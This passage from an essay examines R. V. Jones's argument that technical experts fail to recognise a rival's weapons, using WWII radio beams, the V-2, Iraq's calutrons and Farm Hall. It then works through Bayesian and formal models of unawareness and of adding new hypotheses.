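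### Who succeeds and who fails

Jones sorted intelligence problems by which side had made a new weapon work. Walker (1967) quotes Jones's four cases in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, a book review for the CIA's journal.

| | The enemy succeeds | The enemy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Our experts succeed** | The normal problem, in which our experts can brief the intelligence staff | A worry, because intelligence has to prove a negative |
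| **Our experts fail or do not try** | The most interesting case, because our experts may refuse to believe in the weapon | No problem for intelligence |

The quotation comes from a book by Irving, who later lost his reputation as a historian through Holocaust denial. But the list largely matches Jones's own 1956 article, which gives three of the cases and leaves out the one in which nobody has the weapon. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a later article by Clark for CIA staff, also credits Jones with three. Clark adds the missing case himself and finds it the most frustrating, because nobody can know the limits of a weapon that has not been built.

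The important case here is the one in which only the enemy succeeds. Jones warned of a stubborn prejudice at home that anything one's own side has not done must be "impossible or foolish". An expert who has tried and failed to build a weapon may call it impossible, while one who never tried, or who tried and found something better, may call it foolish. The first is a claim about nature, and the second is about what the enemy ought to want. A demonstration that the weapon works can refute the first claim but not necessarily the second, since an enemy may well do something foolish.

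In this situation, no colleague at home has made the weapon, so none can tell the intelligence staff from experience what to look for. The staff also have to argue with these colleagues. Jones considered this the most dangerous situation as well as the most difficult.

Experts also go wrong when both sides have a weapon. Both sides had night-fighter radar in 1942, and both superpowers later had intercontinental missiles. Yet Clark reports that American missile experts delayed an accurate assessment of the Soviet SS-6 for years by insisting on applying American design approaches to it. The important factor in these examples is whether the rival developed the weapon in the same way, which the table does not record.

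### The argument, premise by premise

Jones never set his argument out formally, but it needs four premises.

Experts judge whether something is feasible by whether the methods they know could achieve it. The radar experts did this with the spare dish, and the scientists aboard the German airship in 1939 seem to have done it with wavelengths. This is usually a good way to judge, which weakens it as a criticism of experts. By 1944 Jones's section had hundreds of reports about German rockets, many of them bogus, and knowing what is physically possible is one of the few quick ways to reject false reports. An observer who stopped listening to experts would probably avoid some recognition failures but make a larger number of false recognitions. Jones thought an expert's opinion should usually carry a good deal of weight.

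The argument also applies only if the rival works under different constraints and so uses an approach that the experts rejected or never tried. Those constraints might be shortages, treaties or a different idea of what is worth the money. But rivals face the same physics and often arrive at the same solutions. Jones was struck by how often Britain and Germany had secretly developed the same thing, such as radar, the jet engine and the hollow charge, a type of armour-piercing explosive. If this is normal, as he said, then it is a reasonable first guess that the enemy does things the way we do.

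Next, the unfamiliar route has to leave traces that the experts misread. This is the weakest premise in the argument that being ahead does harm, because the traces would be at least as unfamiliar to a novice. The expert does worse than the novice only if he holds a strong and mistaken expectation that the novice lacks. Psychologists have tested for this kind of fixation in experiments, but the historical cases seldom include a novice for comparison.

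Finally, the experts' standing has to settle the matter; otherwise their mistake is only one opinion among several. Jones drew a parallel with meteorites. Eighteenth-century men of science considered themselves too enlightened to believe that stones fell from the sky. Ernst Chladni, who had trained as a lawyer, talked to eyewitnesses and believed them, and the French Academy took ten years to admit that he was right. Wartime governments are often less deferential to experts. In both of the famous British disputes, over radio beams and over rockets, ministers eventually acted against the advice of eminent sceptics. An expert's standing can also lead analysts to take a doubtful threat seriously. Clark describes CIA analysts spending a good deal of time on a supposed Soviet laser weapon in orbit because an influential expert had suggested it, even though the project would have cost more than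 the Apollo programme.

Even if all four premises hold, the observer's better understanding may not cover the route the rival has taken. The four cases below differ a great deal in this respect.

### The Knickebein beams, 1940

Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document that referred to a radio system for bombing without sight of the target. In March, prisoners began to mention the name Knickebein ("bent leg"). On 5 June, the RAF's listening service picked up a message from a German bomber formation that mentioned Knickebein and Kleve. According to *Beams from Germany*, an account by the US National Security Agency, neither the head of the service nor his staff understood the message, so he had it shown to Jones.

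Jones was already looking for navigation beams, and he took Kleve to be the town of Cleves, near the Dutch border. He concluded that a transmitter there sent out a narrow beam for bombers to fly along, and that a beam from another station crossed it over the target. The crews would drop their bombs at the crossing, which would be little more than half a mile wide over London. The formation flew only Heinkel 111s, and the British knew what radio sets those aircraft carried, so he could also work out that the beams used frequencies between 28 and 35 MHz. The Germans had disguised the receiver as a set for landing in bad visibility.

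An acknowledged authority on radio waves, whom Jones did not name in his lecture, looked at the same facts and said this solution must be wrong, because waves that short would not bend far enough round the earth for a bomber over England to receive them.

His objection was not silly. The distance to the horizon is roughly the square root of twice the earth's radius times the observer's height:

√(2 × 6,370 km × 6 km) ≈ 276 km

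Cleves is more than 400 km from London, so the beam had to bend a long way past the horizon to reach a bomber there at 6,000 metres. The authority correctly identified this obstacle but underestimated how well the waves would get round it. He also offered another explanation of the evidence, but Jones thought the intelligence reports plainly ruled it out.

Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, also had doubts at first, though he passed the matter on to the Air Minister. At a cabinet meeting on 21 June, someone asked why the Germans would want a beam when there were so many ordinary ways to navigate, and added that British pilots did not need one. Jones explained the evidence for twenty minutes, and Churchill approved further investigation. That afternoon, signals officers met and leaned towards cancelling the search flights, which had found nothing so far. According to NSA's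 account, which draws on Jones's memoirs, Jones said he would tell the prime minister who had countermanded his orders. The flight went ahead and found the beams at the expected frequencies and location.

Accounts differ on Churchill's part. Jones said that only Churchill's personal order kept the search going. Clark says that Churchill, fortunately, did not hear of the expert's objection until the aircraft had found the signal. Either way, the objection nearly stopped an easy test that could have shown the expert was wrong.

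Knickebein supports the premises about feasibility and standing better than it supports the claim about being ahead. The authority was ahead in understanding the general behaviour of radio waves, but Britain was behind in using beams to guide bombers. The authority's judgement was also only one man's opinion, and other British specialists had enough jammers working to upset the beams when the night Blitz began. The British recognised the beams about two weeks after the decisive message, so the failure of recognition nearly happened but was avoided.

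### The weight of the V-2

The dispute about German rockets lasted more than a year. The first hint came in November 1939 in the Oslo report, an anonymous letter to the British naval attaché in Norway. It described many German weapons projects, including rockets, and named a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Some people suspected a hoax because they thought no single person could know so much. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, almost nothing more about the rockets reached London for three years.

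From the end of 1942, agents and prisoners began to report trials of a large rocket. In April 1943 the War Office raised the alarm, and the government appointed Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. Jones thought this premature. He believed that an intelligence officer, like a good watchdog, should bark neither too early nor too late, and that nobody yet knew enough about the rocket to take countermeasures.

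The estimates of the rocket's weight over the next year moved about a good deal.

| Date | Whose estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | Technical advice to the War Office | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| May 1943 | Sandys's first report | 70 | up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Air Scientific Intelligence | 40–80 | not stated in its summary |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys's third report | 60–100 | 2–8 of explosive |
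| November 1943 | Scientists meeting under Sir Stafford Cripps | 60–70 | 10 |
| Summer 1944 | Jones's section | 12 | 1 |
| | The actual V-2 | nearly 13 | just under 1 |

The higher figures came mainly from an assumption about fuel. British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The case weighed as much as the cordite because all of it had to withstand the pressure of the burning gas. Photographs of Peenemünde showed an object about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across. A cylinder of that size holds about 36 cubic metres, and if equal weights of steel and cordite filled it completely, it would weigh over 90 tons. Allowing for a pointed nose and some empty space brings this close to the experts' figure of 80 tons. They reasoned that nobody would build so large a rocket to deliver less than about 10 tons of explosive. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one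 such warhead might kill 600 people.

The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps forced both into a small combustion chamber, and only the chamber had to be strong, so the tanks could be light. About 9 of the rocket's 13 tons were fuel. This matters because the speed a rocket gains depends on how much of its weight it burns:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight after burning)

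If half a rocket's weight is fuel, the logarithm is 0.69. For the V-2 it is ln(13 ÷ 4), or about 1.18. With the same exhaust speed, the V-2 would go 1.7 times as fast as the half-fuel rocket and, since range grows roughly with the square of speed, nearly three times as far. A designer who knew only cordite had good reason to doubt the reported ranges.

Liquid fuel was not a secret, since the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket that burned petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and he and others had published on the subject. The German army had come close to dismissing it too. In January 1932 the head of its ballistics section reported that black powder was still the only practical propellant, but Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer working under him, persuaded him to let the work on liquids continue. The Treaty of Versailles had also left the Germans short of artillery, and this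 shortage, which the British did not share, gave them a reason to be interested in rockets.

The assumption about fuel affected what the British looked for. The experts thought the rocket was so heavy that they insisted it needed a mortar or a separate first stage to launch. The rockets in the photographs had wide fins that would hardly fit in a mortar, and there was little evidence of a second stage. The experts mostly settled on the mortar anyway, and intelligence staff put much effort into searching for mortars that did not exist. The rocket took off under its own power from a simple platform. One prisoner had said that the fuel was alcohol, but nobody had a good reason to believe him rather than the others.

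#### The hoax theory

On 29 June 1943, Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, argued to the Defence Committee for scepticism about the German rocket. He could not believe the Germans would devote so much effort to such an unwieldy weapon. The rockets at Peenemünde lay in the open without camouflage, so he suspected the Germans wanted the British to see them, perhaps to distract attention from a flying bomb.

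Sandys replied that such a hoax would most likely bring a heavy air raid on Peenemünde, which was a valuable station. His argument depended on the station really being valuable, and Jones had an odd piece of evidence that it was. A clerk in the German Air Ministry, who had no reason to deceive anybody, had sent the air force's experimental stations a circular about how to apply for petrol coupons. The address list appeared to be in order of importance, and Peenemünde was above some stations that the British knew to be important.

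The committee decided to attack. On the night of 17 August, Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft and lost 40. The raid killed 735 people, and Jones believed it helped delay the rocket by several months. In October, Cherwell still felt that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest".

He was partly right, since no 60-ton rocket existed and the Germans were developing a flying bomb. But he concluded that there was no rocket because the one described was implausible, when he might have concluded that the description was wrong. Walker blames his stubbornness on jealousy of Sandys, so personal rivalry may explain the mistake as much as expertise does.

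#### Who got the weight right

In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, Jones explained how his section reached its figure for the rocket's weight. In June 1944 a trial rocket crashed in Sweden, and the air intelligence engineers who examined the fragments noticed a pump that seemed to use the fuel itself as its lubricant. This reminded Jones's section of a textbook method for liquefying gases, and they concluded that one of the fuels was liquid oxygen. They then went back through their hundreds of reports and kept only the five that mentioned it, all of which gave surprisingly low weights. Jones told the War Cabinet that the rocket weighed 12 tons and carried a 1-ton warhead, while the experts, he said, still called such a low weight impossible. He considered this a victory for "elementary science unbiased by too much expertise".

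The records of 1943 make the victory less clear-cut. German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943) reproduces the summary of the Air Scientific Intelligence report of 26 June, which ruled out a hoax but estimated the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. Jones wrote the wartime reports in that series, according to Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives. So a year before the crash in Sweden, his section's estimate was as inaccurate as the rocket experts'. The earliest technical estimate, 9.5 tons, was much closer, but probably by luck, since it seems to have been based on a solid-fuel rocket 95 feet long.

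The first British breakthrough on liquid fuel also came from an expert. Isaac Lubbock, a fuel specialist with an oil company, visited the United States in the late summer of 1943 and learned how American engineers pumped liquid fuels into a combustion chamber. Within days of his return he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket the size of the one in the photographs. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* records that ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry between 1 and 5 tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, Dr Crow, who was in charge of British rocket development, disagreed. Lubbock's contribution suggests that experts had misjudged the rocket because they knew only one way to build one, and that knowing a second way helped to correct the mistake.

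The V-2 is good evidence that experts judge feasibility by the technical approach they know, and that assuming the wrong approach can lead an observer to look for the wrong things. But it is poor evidence that being ahead causes recognition failures, because Britain was about ten years behind in large rockets. British intelligence staff had also recognized the V-2 as a long-range rocket by June 1943, well before the first one fell on London in September 1944, although they got its weight wrong.

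### Electromagnetic separation in Iraq

The United States, one of the countries observing Iraq, had once built the same kind of machine. During the Second World War, American engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb with devices called calutrons. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a little of the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs. A calutron gives the atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones slightly more. The radius of each path depends on the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6%. After a half-circle with a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 mm apart and are collected in separate pockets.

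Calutrons can enrich uranium, but they need huge magnets and a great deal of electricity and labour to make a small amount of product. The United States largely abandoned them for this purpose soon after the Second World War because gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, was much cheaper. People watching for secret weapons programmes later paid more attention to centrifuges. Iraq chose calutrons in the 1980s. A state that wanted a few bombs and had money and electricity could accept the inefficiency, and it could make much of the equipment itself from designs that were partly public. Outsiders recognised the programme only in the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War, when a defector described it and international inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

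American experts did understand more than their rival, including about calutrons, and none of them could have called the method impossible. If expertise misled anyone here, it did so by making calutrons seem too obsolete for a serious programme to use, which is the "foolish" half of Jones's prejudice.

Another weakness of the case is that Iraq deliberately hid the programme from inspectors, so outsiders may have had nothing to misinterpret. It counts as a recognition failure only to the extent that analysts before 1991 had evidence, such as photographs of the buildings or purchase records, and misinterpreted it. The fact that they did not expect calutrons is not enough to show this.

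### Farm Hall, August 1945

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes their reactions in August 1945 to the news that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker did not think uranium was involved either.

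The German scientists' own programme partly explains their misreading of the Allies. One of them later told Jones that they had decided during the war that a bomb was not feasible. By Wellerstein's account, they also seem to have believed that their uranium work was well ahead of anyone else's, and they expected the Allies to want to buy it.

The German scientists had received a few hints. A contact in Switzerland once reported to Heisenberg that the Americans had built a plant for heavy water, which the Germans wanted for their own reactor. In 1944 an official asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Accounts differ on whether he answered that this was impossible or entirely possible. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with a colleague, remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on it since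 January 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, whose country was far behind at the time, noticed the same silence in 1942 and correctly concluded that the Americans must have a secret programme.

When the Germans asked about American atomic research, they asked about their own method, which used heavy water. In February 1945 the FBI reported that German intelligence had sent questions to a radio station that the Germans believed their agent still controlled. They asked where the heavy water came from and how laboratories protected people from radiation. By then the Americans were running enormous reactors that used carbon instead of heavy water. The questions also left out uranium enrichment.

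Farm Hall suggests that a mistaken belief in one's own lead can cause someone to misread a rival, as a real lead is supposed to. It cannot show the effect of a real lead, because the Germans were years behind. The men at Farm Hall were also prisoners, not observers conducting surveillance, and some doubt was reasonable because they had just heard an extraordinary claim from the enemy. They began to believe it after hearing the official BBC broadcast, and fairly soon figured out, with some confusion, how the bomb probably worked.

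The transcripts are also imperfect evidence, because only an English translation survives and there are signs that the scientists knew about the microphones. Not everyone expressed disbelief. Walther Gerlach, who had administered the German research, sensibly asked whether the Americans might have had a reactor running long enough to make a new element for a bomb. Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing.

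### Jones as a witness

Much of the British evidence comes from Jones, who had something to gain from it. He had argued since 1939 for a single scientific intelligence organisation with a small staff and one head. In his lecture he said the case for it rested largely on the argument that experts should not have the final word. He left government service in 1946 because he was unhappy with the plans for postwar scientific intelligence (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024), and he gave the lecture a few months later. This may have influenced which stories he told, though it does not make him wrong about the beams or the spare dish.

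In his thesis, *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, Goodchild (2013) complains that the history of the subject has relied almost entirely on Jones's memories, and he compares them with documents from the time. Weaver's review of the resulting book for the RAF's journal, *A Most Enigmatic War*, reports Goodchild's argument that Jones greatly exaggerated his own part and took credit for work that other agencies had shared. But Weaver also notes that people in Whitehall often assumed that anything British scientists had not yet achieved must be impossible, which was particularly clear with German rockets, so the central observation does not depend on Jones's word alone.

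Jones was himself an expert, a physicist who became a professor at Aberdeen, and his success with the beams and the liquid oxygen depended on knowing physics. He wanted scientific intelligence staffed by people who could hold their own with the best specialists in the country. He objected specifically to giving the last word to someone who had spent years building the British version of the technology in question, not to expertise in general.

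Jones's own section made the same kind of mistake when it concluded that hydrogen peroxide rockets drove the flying bombs. The peroxide and a permanganate only powered the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived with their tanks already full of ordinary fuel. The section's experts in German weapons had reasoned from a method they knew, because the Germans already used the two chemicals together in another application. Plans and photographs of the launch sites showed a single fuel store with two carefully separated compartments, and men used to handling these chemicals had joined the flying-bomb regiment. The store even held the right amount of peroxide to get twenty bombs to London. By Jones's account, the error made no difference to the British response.

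Jones acknowledged that there had been "times when the experts alone were right", but he gave no examples, whereas he described the rocket and the spare dish in detail. This omission is the hardest problem to correct for. By his own account, British experts were a reliable help in the most common situation, when both sides had the same weapon. Such successes seldom make a good story, and an expert who correctly dismisses a rumour leaves even less to tell, because the weapon never appears. Jones's examples show that experts can misread a rival in this way, but finding out whether they do so more often than other people would require a count of their right and wrong opinions, which Jones did not keep.

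## Why evidence cannot support a hypothesis nobody has considered

In the first half of 1943, the British rocket experts weighed their reports with some care, but they considered only rockets that burned cordite. Their hypothesis space, the set of explanations they considered, did not contain the right one. Probability theory shows why more evidence can leave an observer with such a gap worse off, even if he otherwise reasons perfectly.

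### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a degree of belief in the light of evidence. It needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is how probable the observer thought the hypothesis before the evidence came in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The observer multiplies the two, then divides by the total for all his hypotheses so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

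new probability of H = (prior of H × likelihood under H) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over every hypothesis)

The likelihood is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence. A loose wire may well make a receiver crackle, but that does not mean a crackling receiver probably has a loose wire, since other things cause crackling too.

The sum at the bottom of the formula includes only the hypotheses on the observer's list. Evidence therefore raises the probability of whichever listed hypothesis predicted it best, even if that hypothesis predicted it badly. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

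### Two observers and one crackling signal

This example is loosely based on the German airship flights of 1939, with made-up numbers. Observers A and B listen to a foreign coast lined with tall masts and hear a crackling in their headphones. The crackling could be noise or ordinary communications (N), short-wave radar (S) or long-wave radar (L). It is long-wave radar.

Both observers agree that the chance of hearing this crackling is 0.10 under N, 0.01 under S and 0.90 under L. But A gives long-wave radar a probability of 0, while B gives it 0.05.

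| | N | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A after one observation | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0 |
| A after two | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B at the start | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B after one observation | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| B after two | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 0.84 |

For A, the first observation gives 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080 for noise and 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 for short-wave radar, so the probability of noise is 0.080 ÷ 0.082, or about 0.98. B has an extra term, 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, more than half his term for noise.

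A applies the rule correctly. Noise is ten times as likely as short-wave radar to produce crackling, so each observation of crackling multiplies his odds on noise by ten and makes him more confident in the wrong answer.

B could have done better without much foresight. He began by thinking long-wave radar rather unlikely, and even a prior of 0.001 would have risen to about 0.89 after four observations. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that only logical falsehoods should have a probability of zero and only logical truths a probability of one.

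The figures in the table hold only if the second observation is independent of the first, and in real surveillance it often isn't. If a loose wire caused the crackling on Monday, it will probably cause it again on Tuesday, so B's probability for long-wave radar should stay close to 0.37. He would need a different kind of evidence, such as a bearing on the source. A bearing would help A too, but he has little reason to get one because he is 98% sure the crackling is noise.

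### Why A is hardly surprised

The first crackle need not alert A that something is wrong, even though his beliefs gave it a probability of only about 0.08. Suppose the receiver can produce ten kinds of sound and noise produces each of them equally often. Then his beliefs gave every possible sound a probability of at least 0.08, and the crackle is about as surprising as any particular card drawn from a shuffled pack. Because noise can explain almost any sound, almost no sound is evidence against it.

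Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe an observer who does notice, a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five test positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she thought the two equally probable beforehand, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one by Bayes' rule.

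She looks for another explanation because the result was very improbable under both hypotheses. She then considers that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, given the result.

Before she thought of the strips, her probabilities looked just as settled as A's. The only warning was the low probability of the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn add the sensible condition that some other result would have been more probable. Five negative tests would have fit a careful kitchen very well, but no other sound would have fit A's noise hypothesis better than the crackle. So an anomaly, an observation that fits none of the observer's explanations well, can prompt a new hypothesis, but observers encounter anomalies only if their existing hypotheses make definite predictions.

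*Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person with a similar habit who is unaware of being unaware. Given new data, he first tries to extend his existing explanation, and revises it only when the data are incompatible with it. Such an observer could keep classifying crackles as noise for years.

### What the observer writes down

The example also assumes that A and B agree on what they heard. The American philosopher N. R. Hanson questioned such assumptions in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already believe. He imagined two astronomers, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, watching the dawn together. Brahe, who believes that the sun goes round the earth, sees it climb above a fixed horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a fixed sun. The same light reaches their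 eyes, but Hanson thought this was not enough to make them see the same thing.

In surveillance, this matters most when someone records an observation. If A writes "interference" in his log, he records his conclusion instead of the evidence, and a colleague who reads the log a year later with the right hypothesis in mind will have no evidence to test it against. The food inspector first described her evidence as five infected dishes. Once she suspects the strips, she has to describe it as five strips that changed colour. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that raw data should be "sacrosanct".

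The radar log at Opana passes this test because it listed times, distances and bearings without any interpretation. Brahe and Kepler could also have agreed on the sun's angle above the horizon. A neutral record is therefore possible, but Hanson's point still applies to the choice of what to measure, since people count the pulses in a crackle only if they already think the count might mean something.

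### Rejecting a hypothesis and never having had it

A's zero could mean that he considered long-wave radar and ruled it out, or that he never thought of it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. The economist Burkhard Schipper uses betting to explain the difference in a footnote to *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025). Someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it will not happen and would gladly bet everything he owns on that. Someone who is unaware of the event is also unaware that it could fail to happen, so he has no view on either side of the bet.

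A colleague can challenge an observer's reasons for rejecting a hypothesis. For example, the radio authority who dismissed the Knickebein beams said that such short waves would not bend far enough, which a search aircraft could test. If the observer never considered the hypothesis, there are no reasons to challenge, and the colleague may only need to mention it.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish a hypothesis nobody has considered from one given zero probability. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, treat every combination of a known action with a known outcome as conceivable, and say that people give zero probability to combinations they do not expect. In one of their examples, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. Because the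 doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, in the model they gave the link zero probability, although it had presumably never occurred to them.

The German engineers of 1939 were in much the same position. They knew about radar and about twelve-metre radio waves, but had not considered that radar might use waves of that length.

An observer can also consider the right hypothesis but be wrong about what evidence it would produce. Suppose A's 0.20 was for radar in general, but he knows only the short-wave kind and so gives crackling a likelihood of 0.01. He will then lower his probability of radar from 0.20 to 0.02 after hearing a signal that came from a radar. A novice with a vaguer idea of radar might put the likelihood at 0.30 and go from 0.20 to 0.43 after one observation. Jones's claim that expertise can do harm depends on something like this, since the expert's knowledge has made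 his prediction precise and wrong. The novice's vagueness would also lead him to suspect radar in many cases where the receiver was faulty.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists and logicians usually represent uncertainty with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. An event is a set of these states, and a person knows that an event has occurred if it holds in every state he considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that such a model cannot represent a person who has failed to think of something.

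Dekel and colleagues start from a story about Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a strange dog comes. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks that a human intruder, a strange dog or nobody could have come. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it. Earlier writers had taken this double ignorance as a model of unawareness. But Dekel and colleagues show that the model makes Watson unaware of the human intruder and yet aware that he is unaware of this, which is absurd.

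They then set out three conditions that any reasonable account should meet. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows event E, U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of it, ¬ means "not", and Ω is the whole state space.

- Plausibility: someone unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a specific event. KU(E) = ∅.
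- AU introspection: someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

The proof is short:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω)

Suppose A is unaware of long-wave radar. Then he is also unaware that he is unaware of it. By plausibility, he therefore does not know that he does not know he is unaware of it. But nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a specific thing, so "A does not know he is unaware of long-wave radar" is true in every possible state, and A does not know it. Standard models normally assume that people know everything that is true in every state, an assumption called necessitation. In a model that makes this assumption, nobody can be unaware of anything.

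Models can drop necessitation, but other natural assumptions cause nearly as much trouble. If people know whatever follows from what they know, someone who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. A weaker assumption is that people know trivial truths about the things they are aware of, such as "if it is radar, it is radar". Even under this assumption, someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

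The result depends on two assumptions of the standard approach. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that a person who knows one statement also knows any other statement that is true in exactly the same states. Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping the first assumption for the states as the person himself sees them, because a possibility he has never thought of should be neither true nor false there.

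*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish the claim in its title. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason why standard state spaces could not model two of them.

Whichever side is right, the table above does not really model an unaware observer. Whoever drew it up included a column for long-wave radar, a possibility A has not considered. Giving A zeros in that column is good enough for the arithmetic, but it does not describe how he thinks.

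### State spaces with different vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with an ordered family of state spaces. States in a richer space describe more aspects of the world. For any two spaces in this order, a rule converts each state of the richer space into a state of the poorer one by dropping the details that the poorer space's vocabulary cannot express.

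Suppose each state in the richest space specifies whether there is short-wave radar on that coast and whether there is long-wave radar. States in a poorer space specify only whether there is short-wave radar. In the true state, the coast has long-wave radar but no short-wave radar. But every state that A considers possible lies in the poorer space, where the statement "there is long-wave radar" is neither true nor false because nothing in the state refers to it. Dekel and colleagues had recommended this departure from the standard approach. It also explains why A cannot be aware of a possibility while unaware of its negation. Both answer the same question, so if he hasn't considered the question, he is unaware of both.

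A can still reason correctly within his limited vocabulary. Heifetz and colleagues prove that what a person in their model knows is true, that he knows that he knows it, and that he knows whatever follows from it. The model also satisfies the conditions that caused the trouble in 1998. It is weak as a picture of recognition failure because nobody in it can know something false. It represents A's missing question, but it would also need probabilities to represent his growing confidence in noise.

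The model also covers several people at once. In one example, a firm's owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation that would raise the firm's value, while a potential buyer is aware only of the innovation. The buyer sees only reasons the firm might be worth more than its present value of 100, and the owner sees only reasons it might be worth less, so they may trade even though both are rational.

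In surveillance, each side can wonder what the other has failed to think of. The British radar staff who watched the airship's plotted position and kept quiet were preserving a gap in the Germans' understanding as much as they were protecting a piece of equipment.

### When a new possibility appears

Suppose A has heard two crackles and is 99.8% sure they are noise when a colleague suggests long-wave radar. Bayes' rule gives him no way to respond, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already on his list. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem, that of old evidence. A has already used the two crackles to reach his current beliefs, so it is unclear how they can now support a new hypothesis.

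Karni and Vierø's answer is a rule they call "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence eliminates some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest stay in the same proportion to one another. When someone thinks of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should fall to make room for it but again stay in proportion. If A had thought of long-wave radar at the start and given it 0.05, his 0.80 and 0.20 would have become 0.76 and 0.19, still four to one.

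They derive the rule from assumptions about choice, mainly that discovering new possibilities does not change a person's attitude to known risks or his preference between two options that differ only in the situations he already knew about. Schipper reports that he and W. J. Ma tested the assumption about risk in 2017 and could not reject it, though their participants became aware only of extra prizes in lotteries.

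The rule does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting probabilities either, so theirs is no worse off. That is fair as a defence of the theory, but for an observer the missing number is the one that matters. After two crackles, A's ratio of noise to short-wave radar is 400 to 1, and he can preserve it in very different ways:

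- He gives long-wave radar 0.05 now and treats the crackles as already used. Noise keeps about 0.95.
- He asks what he would have given long-wave radar before he heard anything, decides on 0.05, and works through both crackles again. Long-wave radar gets about 0.84.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend going back, as in the second calculation. This describes the privates at Opana rather well. When they heard that Japan had attacked, they saw at once what their echo had been. It also explains why someone who finally thinks of the right hypothesis can become confident of it very quickly without new data.

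Going back is also risky, because A now chooses the starting probability after seeing the evidence. Somebody can always invent a hypothesis that would have made that evidence certain. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian learning, which is that a true hypothesis on the list will eventually prevail. An endless series of false hypotheses, each fitted to the data so far, can keep displacing the true one.

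The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. A would therefore assign long-wave radar a probability of 0.05 and wait for new evidence. Two more crackles would raise it to about 0.81, so the rule would set him back two observations in exchange for some protection against clever explanations made up to fit the data. Waiting does little harm if a radar station transmits all day, but much more if the evidence is a single rocket crash in Sweden.

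#### Should the old ratios survive?

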